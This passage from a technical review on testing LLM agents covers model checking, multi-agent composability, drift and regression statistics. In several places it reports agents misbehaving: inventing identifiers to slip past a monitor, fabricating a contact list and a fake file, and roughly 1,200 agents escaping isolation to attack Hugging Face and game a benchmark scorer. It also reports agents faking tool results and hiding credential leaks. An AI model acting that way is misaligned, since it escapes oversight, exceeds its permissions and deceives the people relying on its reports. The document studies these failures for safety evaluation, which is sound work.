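Warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved most of the agent's usefulness. Stopping the agent at the same threshold was much safer, mostly because it then rarely finished a task.

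In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned of a violation in all seven scenarios, as much as 38.66 seconds ahead. But that figure comes from a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%, so the warnings did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At a threshold of 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second.

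### Exact answers in a small world

In some environments, behaviour can be deduced. *Model checking* methods examine every state a formal model can reach to determine whether a stated property holds. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, October 2025) applied model checking to language models that chose actions in three simple games.

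One game, Frozen Lake, has a grid of 16 squares, four of them holes. The player tries to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner, but the ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. The researchers' program describes the starting square to the language model and prompts it for a move. The program records every square the player might land on, with its probability, then prompts the language model for a move from each one. It repeats this until it finds no new squares, which completes a Markov chain. A model checker called Storm then calculates the exact probability of falling into a hole.

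For four of the five language models, that probability was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the game. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but its chain had only four states, and any route to the frisbee needs at least seven squares. The numbers of states and transitions match a player who pushes against the top edge on every turn and slides back and forth along the top row. Finding out that Mistral could not win required checking a second property.

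These were small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and newer ones would presumably play better. The method is the more lasting contribution, and it depends on conditions that few agents meet:

| | In the study | In a typical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Every state and probability known | Partly unknown |
| Memory | Prompt contains only the current state | Long history, often with stored notes |
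| Randomness | Fixed, so a prompt always gets the same answer | Answers vary |
| Size | At most 691 reachable states | Far too many to list |

The program also needs a rule for turning every reply into an action, including replies that make no sense. The researchers record what the model does in every state, which is possible because there are so few, so they don't need to understand the network's parameters. Even so, one model reached the five-hour time limit in the stock-trading game, because each new state requires another query and this model wrote out long reasoning before each answer.

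The same researchers had tried a month earlier to drop the condition about randomness. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) presents LLMChecker, which works directly with the probabilities of the next token (a word or word fragment). Since there are thousands of possible tokens at each step, LLMChecker keeps only the most likely ones and assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state.

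One study calculated how likely Mistral 7B was to use male-associated words when continuing "The player won because". Five tokens of text produced about 255,000 states, which took over 13 hours to encode and check, and the result was 3.65%. But each step kept only about 80% of the probability, and $0.8^5$ is only 0.33, so about two thirds of the probability may have ended up in the terminal state unexamined. The result is exact for the reduced model but only a lower limit for Mistral 7B itself, where the true figure could in principle be around 70%.

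*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. It reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some coding tasks need hundreds. Although language models are random, only one of the 38 studies, ProbGuard, was based on a probabilistic method.

### Where the abstraction can fail

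A state can merge situations that ought to be separate. In the payment agent's chain, "no confirmation" leads back to "call tool" with probability 0.30. Suppose that the request was lost in two thirds of those cases and only the confirmation in the other third, where a retry charges the customer twice. The probability that an order ends with a confirmation and exactly one charge is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.68}{1-0.95\times0.20}\approx 79.8\%$$

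The original chain gave 90.3%. The difference is the 10.6% of all orders in which the customer paid at least twice, which the chain counts as successes.

TraceToChain's tests would not detect this. The agent sees the same silence in both cases and reacts the same way, so the timing is right and adding memory does not improve the predictions. The missing fact is in the ledger, not in the agent's trace. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes this as standard for language-model agents, which never observe the true state of a database directly and have to act on their past observations.

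That history also causes trouble for the Markov property. Suppose confirmations go missing in outages. The first check of an order finds no confirmation 30% of the time, as before, but after one silence the next check is silent 90% of the time and succeeds only 8% of the time. The true failure rate is then 20.5%. If the shop fits the two-state chain to a large set of complete logs, the chain will also give 20.5%. This looks like a successful prediction, but it would happen whatever the agent remembered. The fitted probabilities are averages over all the visits in the logs, so they reproduce the total number of visits and the share of runs that end in failure. (TraceToChain's added counts make the match slightly inexact.)

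The chain can fail when the shop uses it to answer a new question, such as what would happen if every order went to a person after a single silence. It predicts that staff would receive 66% of orders, but they would actually receive 28.5%. The prediction is too high because the chain averages the first check with the many checks made during outages. The memory test would miss this problem, since it looks back only one extra step, and the step before every check is a call. The timing test would catch it, because 81% of successful orders succeed on the first call, while the chain predicts 34%.

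Studies of real language models suggest that what a model has done affects what it does next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) fitted two-state chains to conversations, recording only whether a phenomenon was present in each turn. For openly available models, the state generally carried over from one turn to the next. Errors can stay hidden for much longer than one turn. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. In a chain with states such as "edit file" and "run tests", a run with a hidden error would look the same as a clean one.

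Rare transitions are hard to estimate from any set of traces. If the shop records 1,000 checks and none leads directly to failure, simple counting gives that transition a probability of zero. TraceToChain's formula adds 1 to the count, which gives 1 in 1,004, or 1 in 34 with only 30 checks. These figures come mostly from the added 1. ProbGuard adds counts only for transitions its designers consider possible, which is more sensible but relies on their list. Neither method can add a state that nobody has seen or thought of, such as a second agent charging the same customer.

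Even a correct proof may concern the wrong property. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A model checker given a faulty translation checks a different problem, so it may wrongly report that a plan is safe.

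An agent can also change its behaviour in response to the safeguard. In another study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor on τ-bench blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, though, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past a check. ProbGuard faces a version of this problem because it learns its chain from an uninterrupted agent, then uses the chain to decide when to interrupt.

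### The formal-methods reply

Specialists in formal methods have worked on most of these problems for decades. They hold that a model that merges states should keep every behaviour of the merged situations as a possibility and calculate the worst case. The payment chain averaged the two kinds of silence instead. A cautious abstraction would have shown immediately that a retry might charge the customer again.

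Worst cases can produce false alarms, so the method then refines the model. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) starts with very coarse states and looks for a counterexample, a way for the coarse model to violate the property. If the original system can behave the same way, the search has found a fault. Otherwise, the method splits the states that caused the false alarm and tries again. It doesn't overlook a violation as long as the coarse model includes everything the original can do. Engineers can ensure this for a payment service whose code they have, but not for a language model known only from its traces, and there they have to check any counterexample by running the agent.

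Uncertain probabilities have a similar remedy, which is to give each probability as an interval instead of a single number. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates models of this kind. If the payment agent's calls fail between 4% and 6% of the time and it retries after 30% to 60% of checks, its overall failure rate is between 8.3% and 18.1%. The range is wide, but it shows the uncertainty that a single figure of 9.7% would leave out, and it holds for every combination of values inside the intervals. Storm also supports models in which part of the state is hidden from the agent, such as whether a charge has reached the ledger.

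The chain can represent memory by including earlier steps in its states. Splitting "check result" into "first check" and "check after a silence" fixes the outage example completely. But longer memory requires many more states. Ten states with a memory of the last four steps make up to 10,000 combinations, and each needs enough traces to estimate its own probabilities.

The more basic reply is that all evidence depends on assumptions, as the shop's clean test payments did, but a proof at least has to list them. That is a good reason to build a model even when its numbers are rough. Listing the assumptions doesn't make them true, though, and a precise result can lead people to forget them.

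Formal methods can also be used without predicting what the language model will do. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentVerify, which treats the language model as a component that may return anything and checks the surrounding system for every possible reply. The shop could use this approach if its harness attached the same idempotency key to every charge for an order, its payment service never charged the same key twice, and the model had no other way to send a charge. It could then prove that a customer can't be charged twice for an order, whatever the model returns. The proof doesn't require traces, probabilities or the Markov property. It can't show that the agent will ever charge anyone, because the model might never send a charge. To estimate how many orders the agent will complete, the shop still needs to observe how the agent usually behaves.

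## At which levels must a system be validated, and does evidence carry from one level to the next?

The shop's proof against double charging covers one agent, its harness and the payment service. If the shop then adds the agent that follows up on unpaid orders, and that agent's harness creates its own idempotency keys, the two agents can each charge a customer for the same order under different keys. The proof is still correct for the original system, but it doesn't cover the system with both agents.

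A *level of granularity* is the size of the thing being validated. Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels: the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system of agents, operators and their organisation. Dividing these further into six makes it easier to see what each kind of test can miss.

| Level | Question | Usual evidence | A failure visible only there |
|---|---|---|---|
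| Single action | Is this call permitted and correct? | Rules that check each call | The agent reads card details it doesn't need, and the order still goes through normally |
| Component | Does this part do its job on every input? | Software tests | The payment service forgets keys after a day, but every trial run ends within an hour |
| Trajectory | Is the whole sequence acceptable? | Records of complete runs, with injected faults | Two charges are each valid, but the second repeats the first |
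| Agent with tools and memory | Does the agent stay acceptable over many runs? | Repeated runs with different stored notes | A note about Fridays stops the agent checking the ledger on other days |
| Group of agents | Do the agents behave acceptably together? | Trials of the assembled group | Two agents each charge the customer once |
| Organisation | Do people notice and correct mistakes? | Trials with staff and planted errors | Staff approve every refund without reading it |

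Good results at a high level are weak evidence about the levels below. Apple accepted the iPhone app that an agent submitted, and only the agent's log showed that it had invented a phone number. Good results at a low level can be equally misleading about the levels above. In one military scenario that Richard and colleagues imagine, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different assumptions about troop positions and timetables, so they fail when combined.

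### The composability assumption

Engineers usually test the parts of a system first and then the assembled system, relying at each stage on earlier results and testing only what the new stage adds. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes *composability*, meaning that testers can predict the system's behaviour from the tested behaviour of its parts and the known ways those parts interact.

According to Richard and colleagues, this requires that a part behave in the system much as it did in its own tests, and that the interactions between parts be known in advance. In ordinary software, a written interface specification helps with both, because it fixes what one part may send to another. Between two agents, the interface is often a message that one writes during the run and the other interprets. The second agent therefore receives inputs that no tester chose, and nobody has specified how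 it should interpret them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis written for the Australian government, gives an invented example of how a small omission can make a multi-agent system fail. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. This failure would not appear in tests of the chatbot's accuracy or in tests of the booking agent on complete requests.

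Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with a form. If the field for the departure airport is empty, the booking agent asks for it. A form also gives testers something fixed to test against, which restores part of the composability assumption. But a form doesn't guarantee that both agents understand a field the same way. Two companies may, for example, mean different things by a field called "deadline".

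Attackers can exploit the gap between levels. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. A low failure rate for each model therefore sets no useful limit on the rate for the pair. Because the attacker chose the combination, the 43% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary groups of agents fail.

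### Ten steps and three checkers

Suppose a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90.4%. If they are dependent, the success rate can be as high as 99%, when all the failures fall in the same runs, or as low as 90%, when no two failures fall in the same run.

The larger risk is that the steps may succeed less than 99% of the time in the assembled system. Testers often measure a step's success rate on clean inputs they prepared themselves. If the first step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the other nine succeed only 95% of the time on the previous step's output, the task succeeds with probability $0.99 \times 0.95^9$, about 62%. Testing each later step on real output from the step before it would reveal the lower rate.

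Independence matters much more when agents check each other. Suppose three checkers each judge an action correctly 90% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

If three checkers are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8%. If the three always err together, as copies of one model may, the vote is still wrong in 10% of cases and two of the checkers add nothing. If they respond identically to half the cases and independently to the rest, the vote is wrong in 6.4%. A vote can even do worse than one checker. If every error is shared by exactly two of the three, the majority is wrong in 15% of cases.

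Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, although this figure doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Agents also tend to move towards the majority when they can see each other's answers, so Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other answers until each agent has given its own.

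### AeroEval's two kinds of check

Having checks examine different evidence is another way to make them err differently. Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) tested this on drones in *AeroEval*. A language model writes a program from a mission description, such as surveying a farm. A code check examines whether the program is valid, calls only functions the drone has, and includes every part of the mission. The program then flies a simulated drone, and a trajectory check examines the flight. If the program fails either check, the model receives a diagnosis and writes a new program, which starts again at the code check because a repair to the flight may have broken something else.

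The table compares a single attempt without checks with the full procedure, which allowed up to 15 programs per run. Each mission had ten runs.

| Mission | Successes, one attempt | Successes, both checks | Programs that passed the code check but failed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Farm survey | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Cable inspection | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 | 6 | 64 |
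| Search and track | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 103 |

Reading the code was enough for some missions but helped very little on others. The added checks were also tried on 20 simpler navigation tasks, with an existing system that already revised its programs after simulated flights. They raised the number of tasks completed from 11 to 19, with nine tasks changing from failure to success and one from success to failure.

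Astu and colleagues ran each check alone to separate their contributions, with a limit of four programs per run. The code check alone led to success in 44% of 50 runs, the trajectory check alone in 56%, and both together in 88%. The 28 failures with only the code check were eight deliveries that flew into a building, all ten farm surveys, which started from the wrong edge, and all ten tower inspections, which broke the rules on altitude or spacing. With only the trajectory check, some search programs called functions incorrectly.

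The 88% is probably too high, though. It equals the success rate in the main experiment, which allowed 15 programs per run instead of four. That experiment's ten tower inspections used 128 programs, and the published totals imply that at most 36 of its 50 runs (72%) could have succeeded within four programs. The two experiments used separate runs, so both figures could be correct, but such a large difference would be surprising.

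"Success" here also means that AeroEval's own checks accepted the program. Experts reviewed 15 of the flights and rejected 12, including three that the trajectory check had accepted. Retrying makes such mistakes more serious. If a check accepts a quarter of bad flights, a model that produces only bad flights still has a 68% chance of getting one accepted within four attempts. The chance must have been lower for the tower inspections, where the check rejected most of the flights it assessed. By default, the same model also wrote the programs and judged them, so the checks may share some of its errors despite examining different evidence. The navigation results avoid this problem because a program compared those flights with a reference path.

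### When the behaviour of a group can be calculated

Composability is sometimes a good assumption even for a group. Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon (2004), in *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied small robots that pulled sticks out of the ground. The sticks were too long for one robot to pull out, so a robot that found one raised it halfway and waited. If a second robot arrived and gripped the stick, the two pulled it out together. Otherwise the first gave up after a set time and went searching again.

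The best time for a robot to wait at a stick for help depends on how many robots there are relative to sticks. When there are clearly more robots than sticks, waiting longer never makes the group do worse, because another robot is always free to help. When there are fewer robots than sticks, robots that wait too long may each end up holding a different stick, with none left to help. Testing one robot could not reveal this, since a robot on its own never succeeds.

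The researchers described the same task in four ways and compared how many sticks the robots pulled out over time.

| Description | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots | Two to six robots | Slightly fewer sticks than in the detailed simulation |
| Detailed simulation | Bodies, sensors and movements | Close to the real robots |
| Model of each robot | A chain of states for every robot, without positions | Matched the detailed simulation for teams of 2 to 24 |
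| Model of the whole team | The average number of robots in each state | Wrong for 2 to 6 robots, accurate for 8 to 24 |

Martinoli and colleagues attribute the small difference between real and simulated robots to the grippers. Real grippers sometimes dropped a stick early or became entangled, which the simulated ones never did. The researchers did not measure how often this happened, and they repeated each real experiment only three times.

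The model of each robot is encouraging because evidence about individuals carried over to the group. The researchers set the model's probabilities from the geometry of the arena and from tests with one or two robots, then used it to predict the results of much larger teams. It ran about 25,000 times faster than the detailed simulation. The model worked because each robot followed a short program written by hand, and because the researchers knew the few ways in which the robots affected each other and included them all.

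Averaging over the team then lost information. Suppose two robots each spend half their time searching and half holding a stick, independently of each other. On average, one is searching and one is holding, so a model based on averages treats a helper as always available. But half the time both robots are doing the same thing, so the model overestimates the chance of cooperation by a factor of two. With 24 robots, the error is only about 4%. The two models diverged again for teams of 200 to 600, which surprised the researchers. They had no real teams or detailed simulations that large to show which model was closer.

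### Groups of language-model agents

Agents that communicate in ordinary language can affect each other in far more ways than the robots could. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to find the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

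One agent invented the list, and a test of that agent might have caught the error. The four-day search depended on the shared files and on how the other agents treated them. Using models from different companies did not prevent it.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but that about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

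Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They divided up the search for a way to cheat, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. METR judges that together they reached milestones that agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR examined, and METR could not establish how much of the coordination helped.

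Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack joined it. According to METR, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but treated helping the group as a reason to join. A test with one agent could not have measured the effect of that motive, because there would have been no group to help.

The incident also undermines the usual way of counting test runs. Treating 1,200 runs as 1,200 independent observations assumes that no agent influenced another. Testers therefore have to check isolation for the whole group, for example by having one agent try to leave a message that another could find.

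METR's account is limited because OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact information, although METR states that it mentioned any redaction important to its conclusions. The investigators also relied on AI agents to analyse most of the material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to test the assembled group, but large groups contain too many combinations of agents to test them all. Five agents form 10 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400, even before counting larger combinations. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a controlled environment and adding more while injecting faults where one agent hands work to another. Random variation between runs can also hide real differences. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than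 the variation between repeated runs. To distinguish a group that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 80%, testers need about 900 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### The people who supervise the agents

Many organisations rely on staff to approve an agent's riskier actions. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. An approval rate of 99% could therefore result from either.

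The shop can tell the difference by planting errors. Suppose it slips 50 obviously wrong refunds into the queue on a normal working day, with a safeguard that stops them from being paid, and staff reject 20. If the agent proposes a wrong refund in 1% of cases and staff catch real errors at the same rate, 0.6% of refunds will be wrong after review. Testing the agent alone would reveal only the 1% error rate, and testing a rested employee with plenty of time might suggest that almost no errors get through. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing reviewers' performance under normal workload with their performance when they have enough time.

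Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, because a language model's mistakes often look plausible. If so, the true rate will be closer to 1%.

### Tracing a failure to its level

When a system fails, its developers need to know which level to repair. AeroEval's checks give a rough answer. Of the 293 programs in the main experiment, 142 failed the code check and 103 passed it but failed in flight. But a failure doesn't always begin at the level where it appears. A drone may hit a building because the program didn't use the map, or because the building was missing from the map.

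Reid and colleagues explain why this is harder with several agents. The record of what happened may be incomplete, or complete but too long for anyone to identify the decisive step, and sometimes there is no decisive step. When the shop's two agents each charge a customer once, removing either agent would have prevented the double charge, so blaming one of them is arbitrary. The sensible repair is at the level of the group, making both agents use the same key for the same order.

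Experiments can narrow down the cause. Richard and colleagues describe recording every message and tool result in a run, then replaying the run with one item changed. As in forecasting, replay becomes unreliable once the agent departs from the recorded run. Testers can also vary an agent's stored notes while keeping its tools and surroundings the same. Suppose the payment agent skips the ledger check in 30 of 100 runs with its notes and in 5 of 100 without them. The notes would then account for most of the skipped checks, which no single run could have shown.

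Studies of where failures begin suggest looking early in the run and where agents exchange work. Reid and colleagues cite one that attributed roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination. Another examined a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received. A developer who repaired only the agent that produced the wrong final answer would therefore often miss the agent where the failure began.

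The Hugging Face incident shows how difficult tracing can become. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had also made a tool call appear to return something it had not. The cases METR found were small tests, but they show that an agent's transcript is not always a true record of what it did. Developers therefore also need records that the agents cannot alter, such as a payment ledger the agents have no write access to.

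## How long does the evidence hold when the system and its surroundings change?

A ledger that the agents cannot alter also lets the shop check whether its payment agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests. *Drift* is a change in a system's behaviour over time, whether or not anyone has declared a change to the system. Testers usually guard against it by recording the version they tested and retesting when the version number changes, but many things can alter an agent's behaviour without changing the version number.

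| What changes | Example | Does a version number record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The shop moves to a newer model | Yes, if the supplier numbers every update |
| The agent's memory | The agent stores a note that Friday confirmations are slow | No |
| Tools and data | The payment service starts to forget idempotency keys after an hour | Only for tools the shop maintains itself |
| People and other agents | Customers learn which complaints win a refund | No |

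In the formula for a trajectory, a new model changes the control policy $\pi$, a growing memory changes the histories that $\pi$ takes as input, and changes in tools, data and people alter the environment term $E$.

Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined military system that maintains a picture of activity at sea from one watch to the next. The officer coming on duty receives observations mixed with the system's earlier inferences and cannot tell them apart. Those inferences affect what the system does next, but because nobody has installed new software, nothing prompts a retest. Freezing the memory would preserve the configuration that passed the tests, but the system could no longer do its job.

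There is little research on how long evaluation evidence stays valid. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 14 dealt mainly with validity over time and 105 with behaviour.

### Three assumptions about stability

Richard and colleagues find that established testing relies on three kinds of stability: repeatable behaviour, evidence that stays current, and a fixed objective.

Behaviour is repeatable, in the sense testers need, if trials under the same conditions are independent and the probability of each result stays the same. This assumption is harder to rely on for agents because a small early difference can change the rest of a run. A steady average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their authority during tasks with several steps (its "drift" happens within a task, not over months).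 Across four runs of the whole test, each model's overall rate had a standard deviation below two percentage points. But on tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs. If such tasks became more common in service, the overall rate would rise even though the agent had not changed.

A system's memory, outside services and users can all make evidence about it outdated without anyone declaring a change. Yet evaluators usually assume that the evidence stays current until someone does.

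The objective is fixed if testers can decide at the start what the agent should achieve and the agent then keeps to that goal. But agents are useful partly because they divide a goal into smaller ones and revise those as they work, which makes it hard to tell when a revision has moved too far from the original goal.

### Sensible reprioritising or drift?

In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system reorders military priorities as a situation develops. It may be responding to new intelligence, as its commander would want, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The new list could be identical in both cases, and subordinate units act on it either way. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift, but Richard and colleagues consider them early and unstandardised.

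An experiment can sometimes narrow down why a system's behaviour changed. Suppose the payment agent begins to postpone large orders. The bank may have lowered the shop's daily limit, or the agent may have misread one of its own notes. The shop can replay the same orders with the old limit restored. If the agent still postpones the large ones, the new limit is not the reason. If it stops, the limit caused the change, but someone still has to decide whether the shop wanted large orders postponed.

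An agent given unclear instructions can also appear to drift, as *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulated hedge fund. Agents that seemed to understand their goal kept some money in the wrong stocks. The researchers then explicitly told the agents to use their entire budget, including stocks they already held. With that wording, GPT-5-mini began to follow the goal consistently, but most other models improved slightly or not at all.

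### Inherited habits

The main experiments in that study tested whether agents keep to a goal under pressure. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards cutting emissions. Each stock served one aim at the expense of the other. If $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the amount in the rest, the drift score at step $t$ is

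$$GD_t = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it works against the goal.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted from its assigned goal during runs of 30 steps, while the newer models showed almost no drift or none. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a long first phase and a goal that changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 always recovered within ten steps. The other models tended to invest new money correctly but keep the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

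This matters for any operator who replaces the model in a working agent, because the new model takes over the old one's notes and unfinished jobs. A test that starts from a clean history would miss inherited drift, and the experiment by Kang and colleagues showed that the new model's stated intention to follow the rules is weak evidence that it will. The evidence on inherited drift is fairly narrow. Menon and colleagues used ten random seeds for each trading experiment and took the first set of handovers from a single recorded run. When they tried a simulated emergency room, with only five seeds, they found that the effect depended heavily on the setting.

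A drift score also doesn't show how to fix the drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the goal has disappeared from the text the model receives, from *binding drift*, in which the goal is still there but the model no longer connects it to the right object. If "never charge a customer twice" has dropped out of the payment agent's history, the harness should put it back. If the agent has the rule but checks the wrong order in the ledger, repeating the rule will not help, so the harness should attach the order number to each check.

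*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated, but this result is not a sound basis for a retesting schedule. The figures come from 847 simulated workflows and depend on the simulation's assumptions. The median also presumably covers only systems that drifted, since just 53.2% of systems in the most susceptible field had done so by 500 interactions.

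### What a growing memory does

A rising number of failures is poor evidence that an agent's memory is causing them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email agent work through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's violations, such as leaking private information, accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the messages became more numerous and sensitive as the company approached collapse.

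The researchers separated the two causes by keeping the test questions fixed and varying only the memory. They built up an agent's memory from the first 200 interactions in a stream, asked it 40 questions without letting it store them, then did the same after 400 interactions, and so on. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent's answer was unsafe, the same model's answer without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

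In tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the agent's violation rate generally rose as its memory grew, although nobody had attacked it. On invented records from a medical practice and a university, the rate reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched their whole history broadly. It stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent items. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount stored mattered more than the order. These rates are much higher than users would encounter, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation in a pilot. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates.

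The researchers found a similar trend in agents that operate a developer's computer. In each of 20 tasks, the agent's own earlier note described a workflow that would expose a password or other credential. They surrounded that note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless material about other work, and violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other, so a result for the model alone would not have been enough to predict its behaviour on both, although the difference is only four tasks out of 20. No agent in any combination reported the unsafe behaviour.

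Agents that learn from experience can deteriorate in the same way. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps while they stored experience from harmless tasks. The success rate of attacks on them rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In separate runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

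Users can make this worse by rewarding the wrong behaviour. *MemEvoBench* (2026) simulates this over three rounds by storing each response and adding biased feedback that pushes the agent towards unsafe habits. A real payment agent might learn to skip the ledger check if staff praised it for speed.

Varying an agent's stored memories one at a time can show which one caused a change in its behaviour. In an example from *DriftGuard* (2026), an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories, leaks the user's login details and reports a successful booking. The leak stops only when the influence of one particular memory is removed.

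### How many runs reveal a doubling of failures?

To tell whether an agent has changed, testers first need to know how much its behaviour varies when nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues recommend repeated runs with the model, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) did this for two small, older models, running each prompt 20 or 30 times. That many runs can show how much ordinary answers vary, but they are too few to measure rare failures.

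Suppose the payment agent failed on 2% of test orders before an update, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 4%. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a formula for the number of runs needed on each side of the comparison:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the old and new failure rates. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and set the risk of a false alarm, $\alpha$, and of a missed rise, $\beta$. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, they are 1.645 and 0.842, so

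$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.0196+0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 897$$

To detect a doubling of an agent's failure rate from 2% to 4%, a shop needs 897 runs of the old agent and 897 of the new one. With only 100 runs of each, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would detect the doubling about 8% of the time. A long record of the old agent reduces the number of new runs needed, to about 390 if the shop knows the old rate exactly. Rarer failures require far more runs. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 185,000 runs of each agent.

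*AgentAssay* also requires the observed difference to exceed a minimum size before it counts as a regression, so that trivial changes don't block an update. The shop should set this minimum below the rise it wants to catch. If it chose two percentage points, it would miss a true rise of exactly two points about half the time, however many runs it made, because the observed rise would fall below the minimum. A minimum of one point would not cause any extra misses, because with 897 runs a difference has to be about 1.3 points to be statistically significant anyway.

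The calculation assumes that runs are independent. Pan and colleagues examined records of self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The number of times per mile that Waymo's cars left autonomous mode seemed to decline slightly from month to month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from no change. If payment failures clustered to the same degree, the shop would need roughly 1,800 runs of each agent.

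### Monitoring in service

Live orders provide many more runs than a test does, but checking them repeatedly creates a new problem. If the shop tests for a rise every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Sequential methods are designed for repeated checks. One, called CUSUM, keeps a running score $S$ that starts at 0 and changes after each order:

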